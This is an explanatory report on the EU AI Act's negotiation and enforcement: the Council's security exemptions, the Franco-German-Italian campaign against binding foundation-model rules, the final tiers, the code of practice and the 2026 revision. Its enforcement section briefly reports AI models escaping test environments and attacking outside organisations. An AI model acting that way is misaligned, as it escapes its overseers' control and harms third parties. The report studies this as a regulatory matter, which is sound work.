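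The final trilogue took more than 37 hours. The negotiators first settled the rules for foundation models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace with codes of conduct a few weeks earlier, then spent the last day on bans and security. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on the models and that the Council had the upper hand on security. The negotiators thus gave far more ground to the security position that governments had adopted unanimously a year earlier than to the three large states' late proposal on models.

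The early mandate helped the governments because it already contained the police exceptions, so Spain needed the ambassadors' permission to give any of them up. In its November note, Spain asked them six questions about how far they could move. No government was campaigning for the Parliament's side, so the Parliament's negotiators had no ally in the Council to help them build a majority for a stricter text. When Spain told them that governments had little room to move, they had good reason to believe it.

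The Parliament was less united. Its liberal negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, supported the Council's demands at least for a time, and so did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats, whose party governed Spain. According to Henning, Tudorache's Social Democrat co-negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed the demands. Both sides also wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024. A Parliament source told Investigate Europe that the fight over national security "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

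Timing and numbers may not be the only reasons governments won the exemptions. Governments see police powers as close to the core of their own business, and the treaty gave them a legal argument that the three states lacked on foundation models. Spain had its own interest, because it already used crime-prediction software and its ambassador had called such software an important tool for the police.

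The outcome of the governments' later demands suggests that timing and numbers still mattered. In late November 2023, only days before the last trilogue, eight governments asked the Council to change its position and seek a longer list of offences, which was more than the presidency thought it could get. They could hardly have rejected the whole Act over a few extra offences when it already gave them the national security exclusion. The final list had sixteen offences, the number Spain had proposed in October, and all the ambassadors, including those of the eight, approved the law on 2 February 2024.

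## Why did France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models in 2023?

France, Germany and Italy wanted Europe to have its own developers of large AI models, and they thought binding rules would hold these companies back. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had been making this argument to the French and German governments for months. The governments also had industrial plans of their own, although campaigners concluded that the companies had captured the policy. The evidence of company influence is much stronger for France and Germany than for Italy.

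### How models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal set duties for particular uses of AI, so it had no rules for a model with many uses, such as drafting letters, writing code and summarising medical files. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, drafted the first duties for such systems. In December 2022 ministers included a version of them in their negotiating mandate as a new Article 4b. The article covered only "general purpose AI systems" that could serve a high-risk use. The Commission would decide later, by implementing act, how the high-risk requirements would apply to them.

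OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers adopted that text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *Byte by byte* (2023) that governments put off the hard questions after heavy lobbying by large technology companies. These companies wanted the duties to fall on firms that build products with their models.

The Parliament was still writing its position when ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, proposed that systems producing complex texts without human oversight count as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. In June the Parliament settled on separate duties for "foundation models", a term coined by a research centre at Stanford University.

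The Parliament's Article 28b would require developers to show authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that an AI had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The same Stanford centre checked existing models against these requirements and found that most developers fell well short.

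The duties the Parliament proposed applied to the model itself, before anyone had built a product with it. The Council's 2022 mandate had nothing comparable, so the Spanish presidency needed new authority from the other governments to accept any such duties. The mandate had protected governments that wanted exemptions on police powers, and it also helped those that wanted no rules for models, because they only had to withhold their agreement to something new.

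### The tiers of October 2023

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested orally that basic good practices should apply to all foundation models and stricter duties to the most powerful ones, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Spain worked this into a paper of 17 October with three groups:

- Developers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, test it against benchmarks and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
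- Developers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to let vetted outsiders red-team them and independent auditors check them, and would need a system for reducing risks. Spain wanted to identify these models by the computing power used to train them.
- Further rules would apply to general-purpose AI systems with very many registered business or private users.

The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" group. Corporate Europe Observatory names five, all American: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

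Microsoft and Google disagreed about the plan. On 13 October, four days before the plan became public, Microsoft had asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. In its paper on the tiers, Google (2023) asked that the law state only general objectives and that voluntary codes specify which models to cover and how to test them.

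The negotiators made progress on 24 October and hoped to finish on 6 December, Agence Europe reported in *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

### Four weeks in November

On 7 November, Spain proposed that the Commission alone would investigate developers to enforce the rules and could demand access to their models, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission would also have to test the most powerful models for weaknesses.

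National officials met in the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), there was an unexpected setback when some governments opposed any rules for foundation models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named France and Germany as the leaders of this group. Later accounts also mention Italy.

On Friday 10 November, the Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because Spain did not have a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP that he would have put the law's chances at "0% or 10%" when they left the room.

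On 15 November, Benifei said one possible way out was to exclude foundation models from the law and leave them to a future AI board and implementing acts. He didn't want this, and it would have brought the Parliament almost back to the Council's 2022 position.

On Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated their joint non-paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called a U-turn. The next day the Commission circulated its own compromise, which kept the tiers, applied them to "general-purpose AI" and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks.

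On Monday 20 November, Spain thanked the three governments for their contribution and promised to keep looking for an agreement, while the Parliament's negotiators cancelled an internal meeting. Table.Media predicted that rules for foundation models would not find a qualified majority in the Council. The three would have needed a fourth government to block the law, but other governments also had doubts. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023) still described the Council as divided.

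On Thursday 23 November the working party met again to look for a common position. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council met on Monday 27 November but made no progress on this point, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Around the same time, researchers, think tanks and civil society groups published an open letter supporting Spain's approach. They argued that the developers of foundation models should be responsible for the risks, partly to protect the smaller firms that build on these models, and urged politicians to resist lobbying by large technology companies.

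Spain sent the ambassadors a new text on Tuesday 28 November for discussion on Friday 1 December, five days before the last trilogue. France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany's joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), welcomes the AI Act as a whole and distinguishes foundation models from the general-purpose systems that companies build with them. The three governments accepted rules for the systems, but for the models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles the G7 had agreed in its "Hiroshima process".

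The mandatory part was a model card, which each developer would have to make available for each model. It would describe how the model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming.

An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after a further impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches.

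The competing texts compare as follows:

| Text | Who would have duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | Providers of general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Developers of all foundation models | Deal with foreseeable risks; for generative models, disclose AI content and summarise copyrighted training material |
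| Spain, 17 October 2023 | All developers, with more duties for "very capable" models and widely used systems | Documentation and testing; outside red-teaming and audits for very capable models |
| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November 2023 | All developers of foundation models, without tiers | A model card under a code of conduct |
| Spain, 28 November 2023 | All developers, with more duties for models that used over 10^26 operations in training or have at least 10,000 business users in the EU | Evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, marking of AI content; for the top group, also reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |

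Spain's last text included some ideas from France, Germany and Italy. The Council of the EU note describes the text's obligations as "very limited", and developers could show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. A footnote mentions model cards. But Spain kept legal duties for models and a stricter tier, both of which the three governments had rejected.

### The arguments and the objections

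The three governments based their case on the principle that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the same argument that week in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can use it to write malware. Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral, later used the example of a hammer, saying that the law doesn't regulate hammers but does forbid hitting people with them.

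Cyrielle Chatelain, the French member of parliament questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. A language model produces text that its developer never wrote, and Spain's draft justified the stricter tier on the grounds that developers may not know or understand a model's outputs when they release it. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the rules cover only uses of a model, this company is responsible for faults it cannot fix.

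The governments did not strictly follow their own principle either. They wanted model cards to include red-teaming results and spoke of securing foundation models against abuse, both of which concern the model rather than any particular use of it.

Their objection to "un-tested norms" was stronger. There was no agreed method for telling a dangerous model from a harmless one. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by Aleph Alpha, two other firms and an association of AI companies, pointed out that there was no accepted definition of a "very capable" model and that a fixed threshold would need constant updating. The companies went too far in seeing no link between computing power and capabilities, because developers were improving their models largely by using more computing power. But they were right that the threshold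 was hard to choose. Spain's threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times the one in the final law.

Codes of conduct were untested as well. The G7 had published its code for developers on 30 October, less than three weeks before the non-paper. The governments also wanted the model cards to follow industry best practices, although developers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and deployment, according to the Stanford comparison. Spain instead dealt with the uncertainty by letting the Commission update the thresholds as the technology changed.

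The governments also warned of administrative burdens on European companies. O had written that the rules in the AI Act would in effect prohibit European language models. That complaint was more plausible against the Parliament's text, which covered every foundation model, than against the tiers, which placed the heaviest duties on a few mostly American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments opposed the tiers because they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only large ones had binding duties. A start-up that hoped to rival OpenAI also had reason to expect to cross the threshold one day.

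In May 2026, Mensch and O testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence, where they discussed the cost of compliance. Mensch said that Mistral's compliance team had five people, who also dealt with data protection and copyright law (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said Mistral could afford this with 1,000 employees, but it would frighten somebody starting a company. O agreed that a company as well funded as Mistral had no problem. When Chatelain asked him which articles of the AI Act caused trouble, he could not recall one (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He also said that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but the law only requires them to notify the Commission.

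This evidence only weakly supports the fears of 2023. It does not refute them, because the companies were subject to milder rules than those O had attacked, and founders who gave up or moved abroad would not appear before a French inquiry.

Critics found "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in terms. A developer that published an empty or misleading model card would face only bad publicity, and the EU would probably need a new law to introduce sanctions, which usually takes years. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), published the day before the last trilogue, attacked both the idea and the lobbying behind it. Still, many companies care about bad publicity, and the reporting channel would have given business customers some leverage over developers.

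### France and Mistral

Mensch and two other researchers who had worked for large American companies founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. It raised €105 million that June. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that just over two months after the company's founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department in charge of the AI Act. Social Europe reported that Mistral also opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations.

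O was President Emmanuel Macron's adviser on the digital economy and then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He co-founded Mistral, held shares in it through his consulting company and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. In the summer of 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

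Mistral and another start-up, Dust, were invited to a dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce it the next. His remark shows how quickly founders could reach the president, but he did not mention the AI Act. O and Mensch also sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, with Google, Meta, Renault and others.

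Corporate Europe Observatory calls O's role outsized but does not record him meeting a minister about the model rules, so his personal effect on the French position is an inference, though a reasonable one. French senators made the same connection in December 2023, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

Critics also accuse O of changing his views when he changed jobs, because as a minister in 2022 he had called for more regulation. He told the inquiry that his position had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit) and that the rules he objected to entered the text only in September 2023. That date roughly fits the computing threshold, but not the Parliament's duties for foundation models, which the open letter attacked. But in 2026 he defended the strict rules for high-risk uses and regretted their delay, although they would cost his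 new company, which makes AI products for education. His belief in regulating uses instead of models looks sincere, and it also suited Mistral.

France also opposed binding rules for its own reasons. It had long wanted European alternatives to American technology, and it saw Mistral as its chance for a European ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes sceptics who doubted that a company of eighteen people could compete with the American giants. In 2026 Mensch put Mistral's value at €12 billion and its planned revenue for the year at €1 billion, so the government's bet on the company was better than the sceptics thought.

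### Germany and Aleph Alpha

The German contacts are better documented. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economics minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company first entered the lobby register on 17 August 2023.

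The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models. The German government adopted the same position. But the statement that Aleph Alpha signed with the European AI Forum on 24 October was less radical, and the companies did not oppose tiers. They wanted developers to document all models and red-team them internally, with no further duties for those that published their model and its risk analysis. Closed models would also need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

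The non-paper thus called for less regulation than Germany's best-known AI company had publicly proposed three weeks earlier. Aleph Alpha may have taken a different position in private, or the German government may have gone further to reach agreement with France. The published papers do not show which.

Habeck's ministry was interested in AI before the meetings began. In April 2023, an internal memo recommended "making the BMWK [the ministry] visible" on AI because the media were covering it so widely. This sounds more like a publicity plan than an industrial strategy. By October, when officials from the three countries met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, Habeck was arguing that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. He also called for "innovation-friendly" rules that would cover general-purpose AI.

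### Italy

No Italian start-up played a role in this dispute like that of Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and the campaigners' research contains no comparable list of meetings with Italian ministers. The main documented link is the October meeting, which Italian officials attended with the French and Germans. Italy's motives therefore have to be inferred from its industrial interests. Its government wanted a share in European cooperation on AI, and many Italian manufacturers were more likely to buy models than to build them. Under the non-paper, these buyers would have had more information from model cards, but their suppliers would have had no enforceable duties.

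Italy was also due to take over the G7 presidency in January 2024. A code based on G7 principles would have let it help shape the rules, but no published source shows that this influenced its decision.

### Lobbying or industrial strategy?

The governments' central argument, that the EU should regulate the risk of applications and not the technology, closely matched what the companies had been telling them. Microsoft had asked the Commission for this in March 2023, and OpenAI had made the same case before it released ChatGPT. But the governments could have reached this position without lobbying. The AI Act had followed that approach since 2021, and France had joined other governments in 2020 in warning against classifying too much AI as high-risk.

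France and Germany, unlike the Commission, each had a national company they wanted to succeed, which made them more receptive to arguments that American companies had already tried in Brussels. Access to politicians does not explain the three governments' position by itself. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with industry, yet the Commission kept proposing tiered binding rules.

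In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft president Brad Smith said the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's lobbying on the Act. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap damaged the argument that weaker rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it does not prove that Microsoft directed the campaign. Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models in October 2023, and the three governments later opposed those rules.

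The most likely explanation is that the French and German governments first decided to support national AI developers and then relied on those developers to tell them which rules would harm them. To influence the law, the companies only had to persuade ministers that binding duties for models would undermine that support, and few people with the same access argued the opposite.

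## How much of the three governments' position became law?

France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, but they lost on this main point. The AI Act puts binding duties on every such developer, adds stricter ones for the most capable models, and lets the Commission fine companies that break them. The Act also provides for codes, but they only help a company show that it complies.

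### The deal of December 2023

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose models by the time they broke off at 1 p.m. the next day.

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, announced a two-tier system when the talks ended on Friday night. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), he complained that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU, and listed "let developers self-regulate" among the objections he had heard. He didn't mention that the EU's three largest governments had asked for self-regulation less than three weeks earlier.

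The deal, described in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, requires every developer to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

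The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. A computer cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach that number in:

10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use them, and can change the threshold by delegated act. Governments that disliked a new threshold would need twenty states to object, the same requirement that opponents of nuclear power faced over the taxonomy.

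### Four texts compared

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain, October and November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts; for generative models, disclose AI content and summarise copyrighted training material | Documentation and testing; copyright policy added in November | A model card | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content |
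| Duties for the most capable models | The same | October: outside red-teaming, independent audits, risk reduction. November: risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same model card | Evaluation with adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Threshold | None | Computing power; in November, 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | None; opposed to tiers | 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
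| Open-source models | No exemption for foundation models | Tiers did not depend on the licence | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and training summary only, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Role of codes | None in the model rules | November: a way to show compliance | In place of legal duties | A way to show compliance |
| Enforcement and fines | National authorities; up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | The Commission | No sanctions at first | The Commission; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, one year after the duties start |

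### What the three governments lost

The duties for all models were the least contentious part. Stanford CRFM noted on 1 December 2023 that the Parliament, Spain and the three governments all wanted developers to disclose information. It rated the cost of most disclosures as minimal, because developers already have the information, and found somewhat higher costs for describing training data and risks. The governments and the Parliament therefore disagreed mainly about what should happen to a developer that disclosed nothing. The Parliament won on that point and also kept its demand for a summary of training material, which the non-paper did not mention.

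The three governments had rejected any stricter tier, but the final law included one. One reason is that the Commission itself had suggested the tiers, and the Council would have needed unanimity to adopt a text without the Commission's consent. The three could therefore threaten to block the law, but they had little chance of getting the Council to adopt their own version.

The governments also gave up control over enforcement. Under the GDPR, a company's home regulator leads the case, which is why Ireland's regulator matters so much. The rules for AI models are instead enforced across the EU by the AI Office, a part of the Commission, so French and German regulators don't supervise Mistral's or Aleph Alpha's models. Governments sit on an AI Board, but it only advises the Office. Even the Parliament had planned to leave most enforcement to national authorities.

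Central enforcement has turned out to matter because the national authorities that enforce the rest of the Act are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. An expert interviewed by Euronews (2025) expected governments to differ so much over the Act's bans that the EU could see "the same fragmentation that has plagued GDPR enforcement".

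### What they gained

Codes were the three governments' most visible gain, though Google and the Commission had proposed them too. The final law states the duties in a few general sentences and leaves the detail to a code, which gave companies a second chance to argue about what the duties mean.

The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine breaches a year later, a delay that resembles the "observation period" in the non-paper by Italy, France and Germany. But the non-paper only raised the possibility of sanctions, while the Act includes them and sets a start date, so no government or company could stop them without changing the law. The maximum fine is also higher than the one the Parliament had proposed for such breaches.

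The high threshold is harder to credit to the three governments, which had not asked for one. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) calls it excessively high, and in December 2023 it did spare Mistral, whose models were well below it. But the final trilogue made the threshold ten times stricter than it was in Spain's last draft. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), 10^25 was reportedly a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26 in a disagreement between the Parliament and the Commission.

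Any fixed computing-power threshold will also become outdated. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to smaller models that beat larger ones because their developers trained them on more and better data. The threshold will therefore miss some capable models unless the Commission uses its right to designate them.

The non-paper does not mention open-source models either. Their exemptions came through other channels. Chun and colleagues cite President Macron's open lobbying for exemptions that would help Mistral, and the European AI Forum had asked for lighter duties for developers that also published their risk analysis. The Act requires less. Developers that make a model's parameters and information on its architecture and use freely available are exempt from the technical documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption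 does not cover open models with systemic risk.

A less noticed change may have helped the large developers more. Spain's draft of 28 November, ten days after the non-paper, dropped the requirements for outside red-teaming and independent audits that Spain had planned in October, and the trilogue did not restore them. The law therefore requires less from companies such as OpenAI than Germany's best-known AI developer had publicly been willing to accept. The timing suggests that pressure from the three governments caused the change, although American companies were lobbying in the same weeks.

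### January 2024: the search for a fourth government

The deal still needed a qualified majority in the Council. Macron attacked it within days, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Ambassadors were due to examine the deal on 15 December and approve it in January, but they did not vote until 2 February.

Most public information about the following weeks comes from diplomats who spoke to journalists anonymously. Officials were still finishing the text, and governments had the full version for less than two weeks before the vote. France, Germany and Italy all held back their support. France wanted lighter rules for models and more protection for trade secrets. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, resisted because he feared the rules would burden smaller companies. Austria also had reservations, mainly about data protection.

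Austria could have been the fourth government that the three had lacked in November. With the population shares for 2023, the group would have reached:

18.6% (Germany) + 15.2% (France) + 13.3% (Italy) + 2.0% (Austria) = 49.1%

Germany, France, Italy and Austria together had more than enough of the EU's population to block the law. But the first three wanted less regulation and Austria wanted more protection for citizens, so no single amendment would have satisfied all four. On 30 January Wissing announced that Germany would approve the Act. That left France, Italy and Austria with about 30.5% of the population, and they needed a fourth country with at least another 4.5%. Only Spain and Poland were that large, and Spain had negotiated the deal.

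France approved the law but attached conditions. It wanted the EU to balance transparency against business secrets when applying the model rules and to limit paperwork for high-risk systems. The Commission had presented a support package for AI start-ups on 24 January, including access to the EU's supercomputers. This probably made a yes vote easier to defend at home, though no published document links the two. Neither the conditions nor the package changed any article of the law.

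France was doing what Tanja Börzel, cited by Arda, calls "foot-dragging", which means delaying a costly policy to stop it or to get something in return. By late January France could no longer hope to stop the AI Act without Germany. Sending the text back would also have risked losing the rest of the law, including the national security exclusion that France had insisted on, because the Parliament was about to break up for elections. All 27 ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February.

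Twenty-four days later, Mistral and Microsoft announced their partnership. The same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model at the time, as a closed product also sold through Microsoft's cloud. Governments had justified special treatment for Mistral partly by its openness, but its flagship model now did not qualify for the relief given to open-source models.

### The code of practice

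The AI Office asked independent experts to write the code, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts. The Act had set a deadline of May 2025, but the experts finished in July, three weeks before the duties began.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the transparency chapter, developers commit to filling in a standard form about their model. The form is roughly the non-paper's model card, but it goes to authorities and business customers, and developers don't have to publish it. The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, brings back some of what Spain had dropped in November 2023. Developers who sign it commit to letting qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find suitable evaluators.

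*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as the main signatories of the code. Aleph Alpha also signed. The company behind X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Refusing is legal, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more scrutiny.

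Mistral's signature weakens the argument that binding rules would drive European developers away. Mistral had helped persuade France that rules for models would hurt the company, but then accepted commitments that Meta, a far richer company, turned down. It may also have had little choice, because business customers in Europe prefer suppliers whose compliance is not in doubt.

Commission guidelines also determine who has any duties. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines spare very small developers, though the law itself does not exempt them.

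### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. On 3 August 2026, one day after the year ended, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel can't have filled much of the gap.

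Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) sets out. The percentage becomes the higher figure for any company with a turnover above:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

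The first test of the powers came before they took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. By 1 August the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

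Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. His firm represents such developers in the EU, and he describes the Office as very cooperative until then. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission demanded more from OpenAI and Anthropic in October because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the topics included security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

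The Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By early December, the Commission had not fined any model developer.

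The companies have a serious defence because the Act does not cover research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act goes that far. A developer that sells a model in the EU must assess that model's risks, but the models that escaped may have been unreleased versions. The companies could also argue that both incidents took place before the Commission had the power to fine them.

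The AI Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. The request depends on the 2027 EU budget, so the Council has a say in how well the Office can enforce rules that some governments did not want. Governments also tried to narrow the Office's powers during the 2026 revision of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

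### Did the campaign hollow out the rules?

Some critics think the three governments hollowed out the rules. They can point to the missing audits, the year without fines and the open-source relief. Arda lists the open-source exceptions and the threshold among the Act's main gaps. Some observers on the industry side agree that the three got their way but consider this a success. In January 2026, Werner added a note to *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* (2023) saying that the EU had "ultimately incorporated this approach". In the same note, Werner mentions enforceable rules with penalties, which the three governments had opposed.

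The drafts better support the view that the campaign changed little. The Act has the two tiers, legal duties and central enforcer that Spain and the Commission were proposing before the non-paper appeared. Codes and a computing threshold were also under discussion before 18 November. The main exception is the audits, which the Act left out, though the code has partly restored them for companies that sign. The Parliament's broad duty on every developer to reduce foreseeable risks also disappeared, but Spain's October paper had already limited the heavier duties to the top tier.

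One weakness of this comparison is that governments may have influenced Spain's October paper before it was written. France and Germany had been meeting their national developers for months by then. Dated drafts of the compromise text from October to 7 December 2023 and the working party's notes would show who asked to remove the audits and whether Spain offered anything in return.

How the Commission enforces the rules will be better evidence than the drafts, and its treatment of Meta is one test. If it accepts weaker proof of compliance from Meta than the code requires from Google or OpenAI, the detailed rules are effectively voluntary, much as the three governments wanted. If it asks Meta for equivalent evaluations and fines it for refusing, the code has become a binding standard.

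The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will test the Act's reach more than the three governments' influence. If the Commission loses because of the research exemption, the Act will have failed to prevent the kind of loss of control that its strictest tier was meant for. But the non-paper did not ask for that exemption, and Chun and colleagues write that negotiators clarified it for the whole Act in the December trilogue.

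## How did Germany get machinery taken out of the AI Act in 2026?

Germany could not persuade most other governments to take machinery out of the AI Act, but the centre-right in the European Parliament wanted this and more. By spring 2026 the governments urgently needed the Parliament's agreement to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August, so they agreed to take machinery out in return.

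### From calls for a pause to the AI omnibus

The campaign to loosen the AI Act began before most of it applied. In spring 2025, Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats discussed revising the law during coalition talks. German AI start-ups supported the idea, according to the news site Sifted. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, and in July more than forty European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On 9 July, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

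Those who wanted a delay had a good practical argument. Companies can show they comply with the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. These standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Germany sent the Commission a position paper on 23 October 2025. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* lists its main demands on AI:

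- start the high-risk rules a year later;
- drop the assessment of effects on fundamental rights for high-risk systems;
- give all small and medium-sized companies the relief reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees, which would cover about 99% of EU companies;
- judge whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk by more than its computing power;
- extend the research exemption to tests in real-world conditions.

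heise mentions only one request about machinery, which was to use the same definitions in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. The demand to remove machinery from the AI Act became prominent later.

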